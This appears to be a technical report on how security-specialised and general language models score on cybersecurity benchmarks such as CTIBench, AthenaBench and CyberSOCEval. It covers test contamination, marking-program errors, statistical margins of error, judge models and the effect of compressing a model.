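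*CHERRY* (Kwon and Park, 2026) cites an average score of 72.24 percent for 30 human experts on CyberMetric. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's general chat model from 2024, scores 85.1 percent. The test rewards recalling standards from memory, which analysts seldom need to do, so the higher score does not show that the model is a better analyst.

Some of these tests have also become too easy for strong models. *CyberCertBench* (2026) reports perfect or nearly perfect scores for frontier models of 2025 on an 80-question version of CyberMetric and on the computer-security part of MMLU. Performance dropped sharply on ISA/IEC 62443, a set of standards for securing industrial control systems, and was also poor on procedures specific to Fortinet's products. A power company choosing a model would therefore learn little from a CyberMetric score.

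### One test run from January 2026

Yang and colleagues ran 19 models through ten security tests, five times each. The table shows five of the models, with scores in percent. CTI-Reasoning and CWE-Prediction are Cisco's own tests. CTI-Reasoning has four-option questions that require several steps, and CWE-Prediction tests root-cause mapping on newer records.

| Test | Items | Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
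|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTIBench root-cause mapping | 1,000 | 75.3 | 53.1 | 54.2 | 73.0 | 72.8 |
| CWE-Prediction | 3,000 | 70.4 | 47.3 | 46.4 | 68.2 | 70.1 |
| CTIBench multiple choice | 2,500 | 69.1 | 60.7 | 64.9 | 76.0 | 81.9 |
| CTIBench severity | 1,000 | 85.6 | 81.1 | 86.3 | 84.8 | 90.3 |
| CTIBench technique extraction | 60 | 49.1 | 13.2 | 40.8 | 69.6 | 57.8 |
| CTI-Reasoning | 200 | 41.1 | 33.5 | 39.5 | 59.6 | 64.3 |
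| MMLU computer security | 100 | 78.2 | 76.8 | 84.6 | 87.2 | 93.2 |
| CyberMetric | 2,000 | 84.3 | 85.1 | 90.3 | 93.7 | 94.1 |
| SecBench | 595 | 72.5 | 74.9 | 83.5 | 87.2 | 88.8 |
| SecEval, single-answer questions | 1,225 | 84.8 | 83.2 | 88.6 | 91.9 | 92.3 |

Cisco's small model beats GPT-5 by 2.5 points and Llama by 22 on CTIBench root-cause mapping. On the newer records, it beats Llama by 23 points but is level with GPT-5. GPT-5 scores much higher on CTIBench's multiple-choice questions and on multi-step reasoning.

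Guessing raises the scores of weaker models more than those of stronger ones on multiple-choice tests. Suppose a model can answer a share k of the questions and picks at random among four options for the rest. Its score is then k + (1 − k)/4, so k = (score − 0.25) / 0.75. On CTI-Reasoning, k is 11 percent for Llama, 21 percent for Cisco's Foundation-Sec and 52 percent for GPT-5. These figures are rough because real models don't guess entirely at random, but the gap between Foundation-Sec and GPT-5 is wider than the raw scores suggest.

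Qwen3-8B, a general model of the same size, beats Foundation-Sec on half of the tests, including all four tests of broad knowledge. On SecBench it leads by 11 points. For general questions about security, a buyer may gain more from a newer general model than from a specialised one.

On technique extraction, GPT-4.1 unexpectedly beats the newer GPT-5 by 12 points, and gpt-oss-20b scores 47.8, while the larger gpt-oss-120b scores 28.2. Larger models may list more techniques and so lose precision. The test has only 60 descriptions, so this ranking is weak evidence about which model reads threat reports best.

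These comparisons have aged. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and OpenAI has since released stronger models.

### CyberPal 2.0 by size

Levi and colleagues compared each CyberPal model with the finished chat or reasoning version of the general model it came from. The base models date from 2025. The table shows scores on five of the nine tests, in percent, with the gain or loss in percentage points in brackets.

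| Parameters | Root-cause mapping | CTIBench multiple choice | SecEval | CyberMetric | Relationship prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 81.2 (+31.2) | 69.7 (+7.8) | 59.0 (+1.6) | 87.8 (+0.4) | 77.1 (+9.1) |
| 8 billion | 86.0 (+22.7) | 75.2 (+12.0) | 66.9 (+10.7) | 89.9 (+1.4) | 87.7 (+27.0) |
| 14 billion | 86.0 (+15.5) | 75.5 (+11.2) | 69.7 (+8.2) | 90.0 (+0.1) | 92.9 (+34.5) |
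| 20 billion | 87.4 (+18.5) | 75.7 (+11.1) | 72.9 (+5.2) | 89.1 (−1.1) | 87.7 (+22.2) |

IBM used different prompts from Cisco's and about twice as many root-cause items, so the scores in the two tables are not directly comparable. In another developer's run, the 20-billion-parameter model scored only 72.8 percent on root-cause mapping.

CyberMetric leaves little room for improvement because the general models already score about 90 percent. The share of errors that training removed is a fairer measure. For the 8-billion-parameter model, training removed 62 percent of errors on root-cause mapping, 33 percent on CTIBench's multiple-choice questions, 25 percent on SecEval and 12 percent on CyberMetric. CyberMetric's share is still the lowest, so the limited room explains only part of the difference between the tests.

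### Newer tests and models

AthenaBench, from November 2025, is the most direct successor to CTIBench. Its vulnerability records date from January to July 2025, and its software can collect newer ones from the NVD. AthenaBench adds a task in which the model recommends defences from ATT&CK's list of mitigations. The table shows five of the twelve models that Alam and colleagues tested, including Trend Micro's Llama-Primus-Merged, a specialised version of Llama 3.1-8B.

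| Task | Llama 3.1-8B | Llama-Primus-Merged | Qwen3-8B | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 71.8 | 76.3 | 75.7 | 85.2 | 92.0 |
| Root-cause mapping | 42.8 | 56.6 | 48.9 | 71.3 | 71.6 |
| Severity | 74.0 | 71.9 | 82.6 | 84.7 | 85.4 |
| Technique extraction | 16.4 | 33.8 | 11.8 | 51.6 | 76.0 |
| Recommending mitigations (F1) | 3.6 | 6.6 | 5.5 | 20.2 | 32.6 |
| Naming the attacker | 24.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 |

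Small models do very badly at technique extraction here. Qwen3-8B scores 11.8 percent, compared with 40.8 on Cisco's run of the CTIBench task. Among other differences between the two tasks, Cisco put the full list of technique numbers in the prompt. A team that wants a small model to tag reports should probably do the same.

The mitigation scores understate the model's performance because the published prompt requires exactly four mitigations. If ATT&CK lists only one for a technique, a model that follows the prompt can reach a precision of at most 1/4 and an F1 of at most 0.4.

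Web search raised GPT-5's score from 32.6 to 51.9 on mitigations and from 39 to 63 percent on naming the attacker. In one mitigation item, an intruder plugs a small remote-control device into a workstation. With search, GPT-5 found the ATT&CK page and gave the listed answer, which is to restrict what hardware people can install. Without search, it recommended dividing up the network so that nobody could reach the device, which is also sensible but isn't the listed answer.

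*CTIConnect* (2025) points out that CTIBench is a closed-book test, and offers a test in which models can retrieve documents from several kinds of threat-intelligence source. A buyer who plans to connect the model to such sources should also test it with retrieval, because models may rank differently than they do on a closed-book test.

Results for models from 2026 are patchier. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (March 2026) reports that Alibaba's coding model scores about the same as DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7 on a shortened AthenaBench but falls short on root-cause mapping and on naming the attacker.

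In *MiST*, Ovadia, Ben Zaken and colleagues (September 2026) presented specialised models with 8 and 32 billion parameters. To make training material, they had a language model rewrite a small collection of expert-checked documents as textbook chapters, questions and explanations. The average score on their security tests rose by 13.1 points for the smaller model and 8.6 for the larger. From the relative gains they report, the final averages work out at about 62 and 63 percent, so having four times as many parameters made little difference after specialisation. They describe the models as competitive with larger ones, in a comparison that includes OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini.

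### Why specialisation helps most with labels

General models have improved on almost every task except root-cause mapping. GPT-4 scored 72.0 percent on that task in 2024, and GPT-5 scored 72.8 percent in Cisco's January 2026 run. On AthenaBench, GPT-4o and GPT-5 differ by 24 points on technique extraction but by only 0.3 points on root-cause mapping. If root-cause mapping depended mainly on reasoning or on understanding security, the newer model should have scored clearly higher.

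CWE-Prediction depends heavily on knowing how the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) labels flaws. Sometimes the model only has to match a name to a number. The description in Cisco's published example contains the official title of CWE-79, so a model that has memorised the catalogue can answer without understanding the flaw. In other cases, the model has to know how specific the label should be. A flaw that lets a program write past the end of a buffer on the heap, an area of memory, fits CWE-122 (heap-based buffer overflow), but the NVD often files it under the broader CWE-787 (out-of-bounds write). A model can learn that preference from thousands of past records, but can't work it out by reasoning about the flaw.

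*Fine-tuning RoBERTa for CVE-to-CWE Classification* (Mosievskiy, 2026) provides the best evidence for this explanation. Mosievskiy trained a 125-million-parameter classifier, which can't generate text, on 234,770 CVE descriptions in about four hours on one desktop graphics card. It scored 75.6 percent on CTIBench's root-cause task, level with Cisco's reasoning model, which is 64 times as large.

Mosievskiy took his training labels from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, which tends to choose more specific CWEs than the NVD does. This lowered the classifier's score a lot. In 109 of the 1,000 test items, its answer was a broader or narrower version of the recorded CWE. Counting those as right would raise its score to 86.5 percent. For CWE-787, it matched the record only 24 percent of the time, mostly because it named a particular kind of overflow instead.

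Mosievskiy also reviewed 100 cases in which Claude and the NVD disagreed. He judged Claude clearly more accurate in 72 and the NVD in 3, and found the rest acceptable either way or unclear. He worked alone and is not a CWE specialist, so the exact split is uncertain. Still, a high score on this task partly reflects how well a model imitates the database, including its mistakes. Imitating the database is more useful to a team whose other tools expect NVD labels than to a developer who wants to know exactly what went wrong in the code.

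A few billion more words of security text add little to a model's broad knowledge, because general models have already trained on many of the standards, textbooks and product manuals on the web. Performance on questions with several linked steps seems to depend more on a model's size and general training. On CTI-Reasoning, Foundation-Sec scored only 7.6 points higher than Llama, and GPT-5 scored 23 points higher than Foundation-Sec.

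CyberPal's large gains on relationship prediction, the test of links between catalogue entries, don't show that the models would reason better about an unfamiliar incident. IBM researchers designed both the test and the training data, so the models had already been trained to explain very similar links.

### Where specialised models score below general ones

Security training sometimes lowers a model's scores on security tests. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Cisco's Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning come from the same base model, but Cisco's model scores 0.8 points lower on CyberMetric and 2.4 points lower on SecBench. The largest CyberPal model scores about a point lower than gpt-oss-20b on both CyberMetric and a test of linking weaknesses to their technical effects.

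Trend Micro's model shows a sharper trade-off. On AthenaBench, it beat Llama 3.1-8B by 14 points on root-cause mapping but trailed it by 2 points on severity and 7 on naming the attacker, though the last test used only 100 reports. In Cisco's run, it scored 5.8 percent on technique extraction, compared with Llama's 13.2 percent.

Some very low scores come from the format of the answer. DeepHat-V1-7B, another specialised model, scored 4.5 percent on severity in Cisco's run. Yang and colleagues explain that it often failed to put its answer on the last line, where the marking program read it. The score still matters, because a SOC that feeds answers into a ticketing system would have the same problem.

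A model trained for one task can also do well on it and badly on related ones. In *CyberSecQwen-4B*, Mulia (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on about 14,800 examples, nearly half of them CVEs with their CWEs. Its score on root-cause mapping rose from 51.9 to 66.6 percent. On CTIBench's multiple-choice questions, it scored 58.7 percent, better than the chat version he started from (47.3) but worse than Alibaba's raw version with five worked examples in the prompt (66.7). He then tried 14 demonstration questions and rejected the model's answers to seven. For example, it gave the wrong technique number for an intruder who used a scheduled task to stay on a machine, and it described the password-stealing tool Mimikatz as a "ransomware loader".

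### What 75 percent means for 100 CVEs a day

A team that labels 100 CVEs a day with a model that is 75 percent accurate should expect about 25 labels to differ from the NVD's. Cisco's result on newer records suggests about 30, and GPT-5 would do no better. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, about 53 would differ.

Many of these differences are minor. If the errors follow the same pattern as those of Mosievskiy's classifier, about 11 of the 100 labels will be broader or narrower than the recorded one, and 13 or 14 will name a different weakness. In some of those cases, the model's label will be correct and the recorded one will be wrong.

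The errors also cluster by weakness type. Mosievskiy's classifier was right more than 95 percent of the time on types with distinctive vocabulary, but it did poorly on 32 of its 205 types, nearly all of them rare. Suppose 60 of the day's 100 CVEs are common web flaws, and the model gets 95 percent of those right. It then makes only 3 of its 25 errors on those 60 and the other 22 on the remaining 40, where it is right just 45 percent of the time. The model may therefore do better than its score for a team that mostly handles website plugins and much worse for one that looks after industrial equipment.

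A wrong CWE seldom changes how soon a team patches a flaw, because that usually depends on the flaw's severity and whether attackers are already exploiting it. A wrong label is more likely to send the ticket to the wrong developers or distort a monthly count of flaw types. Showing the analyst several candidates instead of one can reduce the damage. On Mosievskiy's own test set, which is easier than CTIBench, the classifier's first choice was right 87.4 percent of the time, and its top three included the right label 94.7 percent of the time.

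## Checking whether a benchmark score can be trusted

A published score can be too high because the model trained on the test questions, or too low because the marking program misread its answers. A lead over another model can also be due to chance. Most scores for small security models come from the companies that made them, so a buyer should check for these problems before relying on a score.

### Test questions in the training data

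Contamination means that test questions or their answers are in the training data, so the score partly measures memory. Weerawardhena and colleagues searched public collections of training examples for questions from security tests, using four methods:

- Exact match looks for the test question word for word. It misses any rewording.
- N-gram overlap looks for shared runs of consecutive tokens, in this case eight at a time. Cisco flagged a question if more than half of its tokens lined up with a training passage. This catches light edits but also questions built on the same template. One match paired a question about whether a crane could lift Mount Everest with one about Mount Emei.
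- Embedding similarity turns both texts into vectors and compares them by cosine, as retrieval does. Cisco settled on a minimum of 0.8. This can find paraphrases, but security texts share so much vocabulary that unrelated ones also score high.
- In the model-judged check, a language model reads the pairs that the embedding search found and decides which are real overlaps.

The table shows the percentage of test questions that each method found in two training sets. Primus-Reasoning is Trend Micro's collection of reasoning examples, and Alpaca is a general collection of requests and answers.

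| Training set | Test | Exact match | N-gram overlap | Embedding similarity | Model-judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primus-Reasoning | CTIBench root-cause mapping | 83.1 | 78.8 | 91.5 | 74.9 |
| Primus-Reasoning | CTIBench severity | 83.1 | 78.2 | 78.4 | 72.6 |
| Primus-Reasoning | CTIBench multiple choice | 33.4 | 32.0 | 13.5 | 10.2 |
| Alpaca | CyberMetric, 500 questions | 0.0 | 0.0 | 33.2 | 2.2 |

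Trend Micro disclosed that it built Primus-Reasoning from CTIBench tasks, so the first three rows mainly test the methods for finding overlap. The methods all find most of the root-cause questions in the set, but their estimates range from 75 to 92 percent. On the multiple-choice questions, the embedding search found far fewer than exact matching did, probably because Cisco set it to skip near-identical pairs. In the Alpaca row, the embedding search overcounted. It matched a third of CyberMetric to Alpaca, but a model that read the pairs rejected nearly all of them. An audit therefore needs exact matching to find copies and an embedding search, with its matches checked, to find paraphrases.

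Contamination can easily happen by accident. The public NVD page for a CVE contains the answer to a root-cause question about it, so anyone who collects vulnerability records may collect test answers too. According to *CyberSecQwen-4B*, 72.3 percent of the CTIBench test set overlapped with an earlier version of Mulia's training text. He trained the released model on 2021 vulnerability records instead, after removing everything that overlapped with the test.

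IBM's CyberPal models are harder to assess because IBM used web searches to prepare their training data. Levi and colleagues left Trend Micro's reasoning model out of their CTIBench comparison because it was contaminated. They explain how they filtered queries and search results for their own data, but they report no step that removed test questions.

IBM's experiments suggest that the searches leaked few benchmark answers into the training data. Without web search, the root-cause scores of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models dropped by only about a point. But IBM's original examples also draw on public links between vulnerabilities and weaknesses, and the CTIBench answers are links of this kind. Training on the short versions of those examples gave a much lower score, so having the facts in the data can't alone explain the high scores. Nobody has ruled out contamination, though, and a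 buyer should test CyberPal on newer CVEs before relying on its scores of 81 to 87 percent.

### Questions newer than the model

A buyer who can't inspect the training data can test the model on vulnerabilities published after the developer collected that data. Cisco's CWE-Prediction test has CVEs from 2025 and GitHub security advisories from 2024 and 2025. Yang and colleagues built it the same way as CTIBench's root-cause task, so the two scores are roughly comparable.

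| Model | CTIBench root-cause mapping | CWE-Prediction | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 72.8 | 70.1 | 2.7 |
| Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning | 75.3 | 70.4 | 4.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 53.1 | 47.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 54.2 | 46.4 | 7.8 |
| Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct | 70.4 | 61.6 | 8.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 61.0 | 51.9 | 9.1 |
| Llama-Primus-Merged | 66.5 | 55.0 | 11.5 |

A lower score on newer questions doesn't prove contamination, because the newer questions may be harder. Every model in Cisco's run scored lower on the newer set, with a median fall of 7.4 points, and it is unlikely that all of them had memorised CTIBench. The newer questions include GitHub advisories, may have a different mix of weakness types, and come from a period when submitters assigned more of the labels themselves.

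Comparing the models' drops in score is more informative, because a model that had memorised the old answers should drop more than the others. Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning dropped slightly less than Meta's chat model, which is built on the same base model. This is good evidence that Cisco's training taught the model to classify vulnerabilities and not just to repeat the test answers. Trend Micro's Primus-Merged had the largest drop, which would be consistent with contamination, but gpt-oss-20b dropped nearly as much and has no known exposure to the test.

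The newer set also has weaknesses as a check on Cisco's own model. Cisco released the base model in April 2025, so some of the 2024 advisories could have been in its training text. Cisco also keeps the test private, so outsiders can't look for overlaps.

Buyers can collect their own questions. AthenaBench's software does this using vulnerability records, but *Bridging the First-Hour Gap* (2026) notes that GPT models wrote most of the attack scenarios in AthenaBench's mitigation task. New questions are therefore easiest to get for vulnerability classification. Each CVE should have been published after the model's release and any later updates by its developer.

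### Prompts, marking and unreadable answers

DeepHat, a model specialised for offensive security, scored 66.4 percent on root-cause mapping in Cisco's 2025 tests and 43.4 percent in January 2026. The drop was caused by the same last-line rule that badly lowered its severity score. Yang and colleagues say they didn't choose the format to favour any model, and that the other models followed the instruction.

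IBM's results differ from Cisco's for other models too.

| Model | Root-cause score, Cisco, January 2026 | Root-cause score, IBM |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 61.0 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 54.2 | 63.3 |
| DeepHat-V1-7B | 43.4 | 68.1 |
| Llama-Primus-Merged | 66.5 | 63.9 |
| Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct | 70.4 | 68.0 |

IBM's larger set of questions appears to combine CTIBench's main set with a second set of 1,000 CVEs from 2021. IBM also used a different prompt and ran each model at temperature zero, which makes the model choose the likeliest token every time, while Cisco allowed some randomness. Easier questions alone can't explain the gap, because two of the models scored lower in IBM's run. The ranking also changes, with Cisco's Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct beating gpt-oss-20b by 9 points in Cisco's run but trailing it by 1 point in IBM's.

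The test set-up can also decide whether a developer's main claim holds. *CyberSecQwen-4B* reports that Mulia's model beats Cisco's Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct by 8.7 points on CTIBench's multiple-choice questions, with 58.7 percent against 50.0. The 50.0 comes from Mulia's own run of Cisco's model. Cisco measured 65.0 percent for that model and IBM measured 63.2, and either score would put Mulia's model at least 4.5 points behind.

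*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audited eight security benchmarks with ten models and found errors large enough to make a score meaningless. On CTIBench's 1,000-question root-cause task, the marking program could read only two of the answers from Google's Gemma 4, and both were right. The original scoring dropped the unreadable answers and reported 100 percent, but counting all the questions gives 0.2 percent. The score was 70.9 percent when the researchers used a clearer set-up and had a language model read the answers.

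Cisco's Foundation-Sec scored 1 percent on CyberMetric because the prompt contained a literal placeholder, "ANSWER: X", and the model mostly returned nothing. The median for unaffected models was 91.9 percent. On SecEval, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.3 percent. The test allowed five tokens per answer, but the hosting service refused any limit below 16, so every request failed. The marking program then counted a few letters in the error messages as correct answers. Raising the limit brought the score to 81.4 percent.

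Berriche and colleagues then ran all the benchmarks with consistent settings, and nine of the ten models moved at least three places in the rankings on at least one benchmark. On the computer-security part of MMLU, all four specialised models dropped three to seven places. Better testing can therefore weaken the case for a specialised model as well as strengthen it. Others could also reasonably choose different settings, such as whether to give partial credit.

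Berriche and colleagues ignored formatting errors because none of the eight benchmarks sets out to measure formatting, but these errors matter a lot to a SOC, whose ticketing system has to read the answers. A buyer can save the raw responses and mark them twice, strictly to measure how often the software could use the answer, and leniently to measure how often the model answered correctly despite formatting errors. The buyer should count unreadable answers as wrong in both scores and report how many there were.

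### How much of a lead is chance

A score on 1,000 questions is an estimate of how the model would do on all similar questions. If p is the share it gets right and n is the number of questions, the 95 percent margin of error is about

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning scored 75.3 percent on CTIBench, so its 95 percent margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.753 × 0.247 / 1,000) = 0.027, or 2.7 points. The resulting range of 72.6 to 78.0 percent includes GPT-5's score of 72.8. If the two models had answered separate sets of 1,000 questions, the margin of error on the difference between their scores would be 3.8 points, which is larger than the 2.5-point lead.

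The models answered the same questions, though, so a paired test is better. Questions that both models got right, or both got wrong, don't help to separate them. McNemar's test uses only the others. If b is the number of questions that only the first model got right and c is the number that only the second got right, then

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

If the models were equally good, z would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 only about 5 percent of the time. A lead of 2.5 points on 1,000 questions means b − c is 25, but z also depends on b + c. The table shows three possible cases.

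| Only Foundation-Sec right | Only GPT-5 right | z | Chance of a gap this large between equal models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63 | 38 | 2.49 | 1% |
| 113 | 88 | 1.76 | 8% |
| 163 | 138 | 1.44 | 15% |

The lead is convincing only if b + c is below about 163. Yang and colleagues report average scores, not these counts, so their results don't establish that Foundation-Sec is better than GPT-5 at this task. On the 3,000 newer questions, the lead is 0.3 points, or about nine questions. That would be convincing only if b + c were 21 or less, which is hardly plausible for two such different models.

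Berriche and colleagues found a clear difference when they ran Primus-Merged on 500 CyberMetric questions at two temperature settings and got 17.2 and 57.2 percent. From the lower-scoring run to the higher-scoring one, 237 answers went from wrong to right and 37 went from right to wrong. That is 274 changes and a net gain of 200, so z is 200 / √274, or 12.1.

A paired bootstrap can also estimate the lead's margin of error when each model has answered every question several times. The tester draws 1,000 questions at random from the original 1,000, allowing repeats, and recalculates the lead using both models' answers to each drawn question. After the tester repeats this several thousand times, the range containing the middle 95 percent of the leads is the margin of error. Both methods treat the questions as independent, so the true margin is wider if the set contains many nearly identical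 flaws in one maker's routers.

Repeating a run doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions. Yang and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.2 points for GPT-5's root-cause score over five runs, but this measures only how much the score varies when GPT-5 answers the same questions again. The margin of error from using a sample of 1,000 questions is about 2.8 points, however many times Cisco repeats the run. It would be the same at temperature zero, even if repeated runs agreed perfectly.

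Small tests have margins of error so wide that many published differences between models mean little. On Cisco's 200 multi-step reasoning questions, Foundation-Sec's score of 41.1 percent has a margin of 6.8 points, so its 1.6-point lead over Qwen3-8B is no reason to prefer it. A buyer who tests a model on 300 recent CVEs and gets 70 percent should expect a margin of about 5 points. A test of that size can separate a good model from a poor one, but it usually can't show which of two good models is better.

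### What the questions cover and whether the answers are right

The best-known tests contain few questions about a SOC's daily work. Weerawardhena and colleagues sorted the questions by subject and found far too many about application security, especially in CTIBench, and too few about security operations and cloud systems. Levi and colleagues' nine tests also favour application security, though they describe the tests as closely aligned with organisations' priorities, including security operations. When they had a language model assign each question to one or more subjects, application security received 5,723 labels, security operations 1,531 and cloud security 334. Almost every root-cause question was about application security.

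Adding more tests doesn't necessarily solve this. Berriche and colleagues classified more than 95 percent of the questions in CyberMetric, SecBench and two other benchmarks as tests of knowledge, not analysis. In their results, a single underlying scale accounted for 95 percent of the variation in scores across 23 tasks, so most of the tasks separated strong models from weak ones in much the same way. Their ten models ranged from 8 billion parameters to frontier systems, so general ability was bound to dominate the differences in scores, and the tasks might be more informative for models of similar strength. Even so, a high average over many such tests is not much better evidence than a high score on one.

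Errors in the answer keys are another problem. Berriche and colleagues picked out 1,140 questions on which most models disagreed with the official answer, and had an automated checker with web search review 998 of them. It marked the official answer wrong in 238 cases (24 percent) and right in 653, and left the rest unresolved. The 24 percent applies only to these disputed questions, not to the benchmarks as a whole. The review does show that when most models disagree with the key, the key is usually right.

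CWE labels are more open to dispute, as Mosievskiy's review of the disagreements between Claude and the NVD showed. A lead of 2.5 points on 1,000 questions is a net difference of 25 answers, so a few dozen debatable labels could create or remove it. Only the questions that two models answered differently can affect the comparison between them, so a buyer can guard against this by having a security specialist review just those questions, without telling the specialist which model gave which answer.

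### Language models as judges

A program can't grade an incident summary or an explanation of a vulnerability, so developers often ask another language model which of two answers is better. Levi and colleagues tested this method with 115 open questions that thirty security experts wrote on subjects such as risky commands, network security and threat intelligence. OpenAI's o3 compared pairs of answers and agreed with the experts' preferences in 80 percent of cases, and in over 90 percent when it also had reference documents containing the information needed to answer.

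If ties are rare, a coin toss would agree with the experts about half the time, so 80 percent agreement is less impressive than it sounds. A judge's random mistakes also make two models look more evenly matched. If experts prefer one model's answers 70 percent of the time, a judge that agrees with the experts 80 percent of the time would prefer them only 62 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2). A judge with 90 percent agreement would prefer them 66 percent of the time.

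Systematic mistakes are worse because they can favour the wrong model. Judges tend to favour the first answer or the longer one. Levi and colleagues ran each comparison in both orders and scored it so that contradictory verdicts cancelled out. They also instructed the judge not to favour length, but they don't report whether this worked. Length bias matters for CyberPal because IBM's method turns short answers into long, structured ones. The judge and the model that rewrote the training answers also both came from OpenAI, so they may share some biases.

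Judging is easier when there is a known right answer. Berriche and colleagues found that two judge models gave the same verdict 99.6 percent of the time when deciding only whether a response matched the answer key. Two models can share a mistake, so the researchers also had people check a sample. A buyer can do the same with open answers by having analysts compare 50 to 100 pairs of them before looking at the judge's verdicts. The reference documents take expert time to prepare, but without them the judge disagreed with the experts about twice as often.

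### Testing the compressed version

Developers usually report scores for uncompressed models, but many organisations will run compressed ones to save memory. Levi and colleagues measured modest average losses for compressed CyberPal models, but the effect differed greatly between tasks. The table shows the change in points from the uncompressed model at one byte and at half a byte per parameter.

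| Test | 4 billion, one byte | 4 billion, half a byte | 8 billion, one byte | 8 billion, half a byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root-cause mapping | +0.6 | −4.2 | −1.1 | −3.1 |
| CTIBench multiple choice | −0.4 | −3.9 | −1.1 | −4.7 |
| ATT&CK questions with misleading options | +0.2 | +0.9 | −2.1 | −9.4 |
| Relationship prediction | +1.2 | +1.3 | −0.9 | −3.9 |

The largest loss was on multiple-choice questions about ATT&CK entries, where IBM had picked wrong options that were likely to confuse a model. The 8-billion-parameter model dropped from 87.6 to 78.2 percent when compressed to half a byte per parameter. The smaller model lost nothing on the same test, but it had scored only 68.0 percent to begin with. Compression may do the most damage where a model has to distinguish between similar entries, as it often does when tagging threat reports.

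IBM used a simple method that compresses the parameters as the model loads. More careful methods adjust the compression using sample text and may lose less, so these figures don't apply to every compressed file a buyer can download.

Compression can also slow a model down. On an NVIDIA H100, a data-centre graphics card, the 4-billion-parameter CyberPal took 4.1 seconds to write 128 tokens uncompressed, 5.3 seconds at half a byte per parameter and 22.5 seconds at one byte. Levi and colleagues suspect that the software had to convert the one-byte parameters back before each calculation. A team that chooses one byte for its accuracy could therefore find that the model can't keep up with the alerts.

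The final test should use the exact model file, software, system prompt and length limits that analysts will have. If the model has been compressed, the uncompressed version should be run on the same questions so that the two can be compared question by question. Reading the answers that changed from right to wrong shows which tasks the compression has damaged.

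## Testing on threat reports, alerts and source code

In CTIBench and similar tests, a model reads a few sentences and gives one short answer. Analysts work with long reports, thousands of log entries and whole code repositories, and must find the relevant part before they can judge it. On material like this, small models usually score lower, and the ranking of models can change.

### Threat reports

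Levi and colleagues tested the CyberPal models on three tasks closer to an analyst's work. For technique recognition, they collected reports that ATT&CK cites as evidence that a known attack campaign used a technique. The model read each report and picked the technique from a list.

For severity re-scoring, the model had to adjust the public CVSS score of a 2025 CVE to fit one affected product. For example, a flaw with a high public score may do less damage in a product that runs with few privileges. Security experts had already scored each product, and the result depends on the average distance between the model's scores and theirs, as in CTIBench.

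The third task comes from *CyberSOCEval* (2025), a benchmark by Meta and CrowdStrike. Its threat-intelligence questions cover full reports, supplied as page images, and ask, for instance, which sectors the attacker targeted. The benchmark also has malware questions based on the output of CrowdStrike's sandbox, a sealed machine that runs a suspicious file and records its network traffic and the processes the file starts. Language models helped write the malware questions, and people checked them. IBM left the malware questions out because of their length.

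CyberSOCEval scores each answer in two ways because a question can have several right options. Exact match gives credit only if the model picks all the right options and no others. The Jaccard score divides the number of options that appear in both the model's answer and the answer key by the number that appear in either. If A and C are right and the model picks A, C and D, it scores 0 on exact match and 2/3 on Jaccard.

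| Model | Technique recognition | Severity re-scoring | CyberSOCEval reports, exact match | CyberSOCEval reports, Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 74.0 | 78.3 | 6.0 | 10.1 |
| CyberPal, 4 billion | 82.8 | 83.0 | 19.4 | 51.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.0 | 82.5 | 42.9 | 58.6 |
| CyberPal, 8 billion | 78.3 | 83.4 | 38.6 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 79.3 | 74.0 | 43.5 | 63.1 |
| CyberPal, 14 billion | 85.3 | 83.3 | 45.1 | 67.8 |
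| GPT-4o | – | – | 53.6 | 73.2 |

Recognizing techniques from a list is much easier than tagging a report from scratch. Qwen3-8B scores 74 percent here, but it scored 40.8 percent in Cisco's run of CTIBench's extraction task and 11.8 percent on AthenaBench's version. The measures differ, but the extraction texts are short descriptions, so length can't explain the gap. The list of options probably does, because the model only has to compare a few techniques with the text instead of finding every technique and determining when to stop.

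A team could use this difference by having an encoder propose the 20 most likely techniques and a small model choose among them. The small model cannot choose a technique that the encoder leaves out, so the team would have to measure the encoder's performance too.

The 4-billion-parameter CyberPal scored 4.5 points higher than the 8-billion-parameter version on technique recognition. All the unrounded scores are multiples of 0.25%, which suggests that the test had about 400 questions and that each score has a margin of error near 4 points. The gap is therefore weak evidence that the smaller model is better.

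On severity re-scoring, the CyberPal models are off by about 1.7 points on average, which is enough to change a flaw's rating. Oddly, among the general models, Qwen3-14B scored lower than Qwen3-4B. IBM counted an answer without a readable score as a 10-point error, which could explain much of the difference. A model otherwise as accurate as CyberPal would drop from 83 to 74 if 11 percent of its answers were unreadable.

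The published results also lack the obvious baseline of leaving each public score unchanged. If the experts rarely changed a score by much, that baseline could do as well as the models. A buyer who repeats this test should calculate the baseline first.

The comparison between small and large models changes most on CyberSOCEval, which uses full reports. On CTIBench's short multiple-choice questions, the 14-billion-parameter CyberPal ranked above OpenAI's o1, and even the 8-billion-parameter version was competitive with GPT-4o. On CyberSOCEval, the 14-billion-parameter model trailed GPT-4o by 8.5 points on exact match. Current frontier models are probably further ahead.

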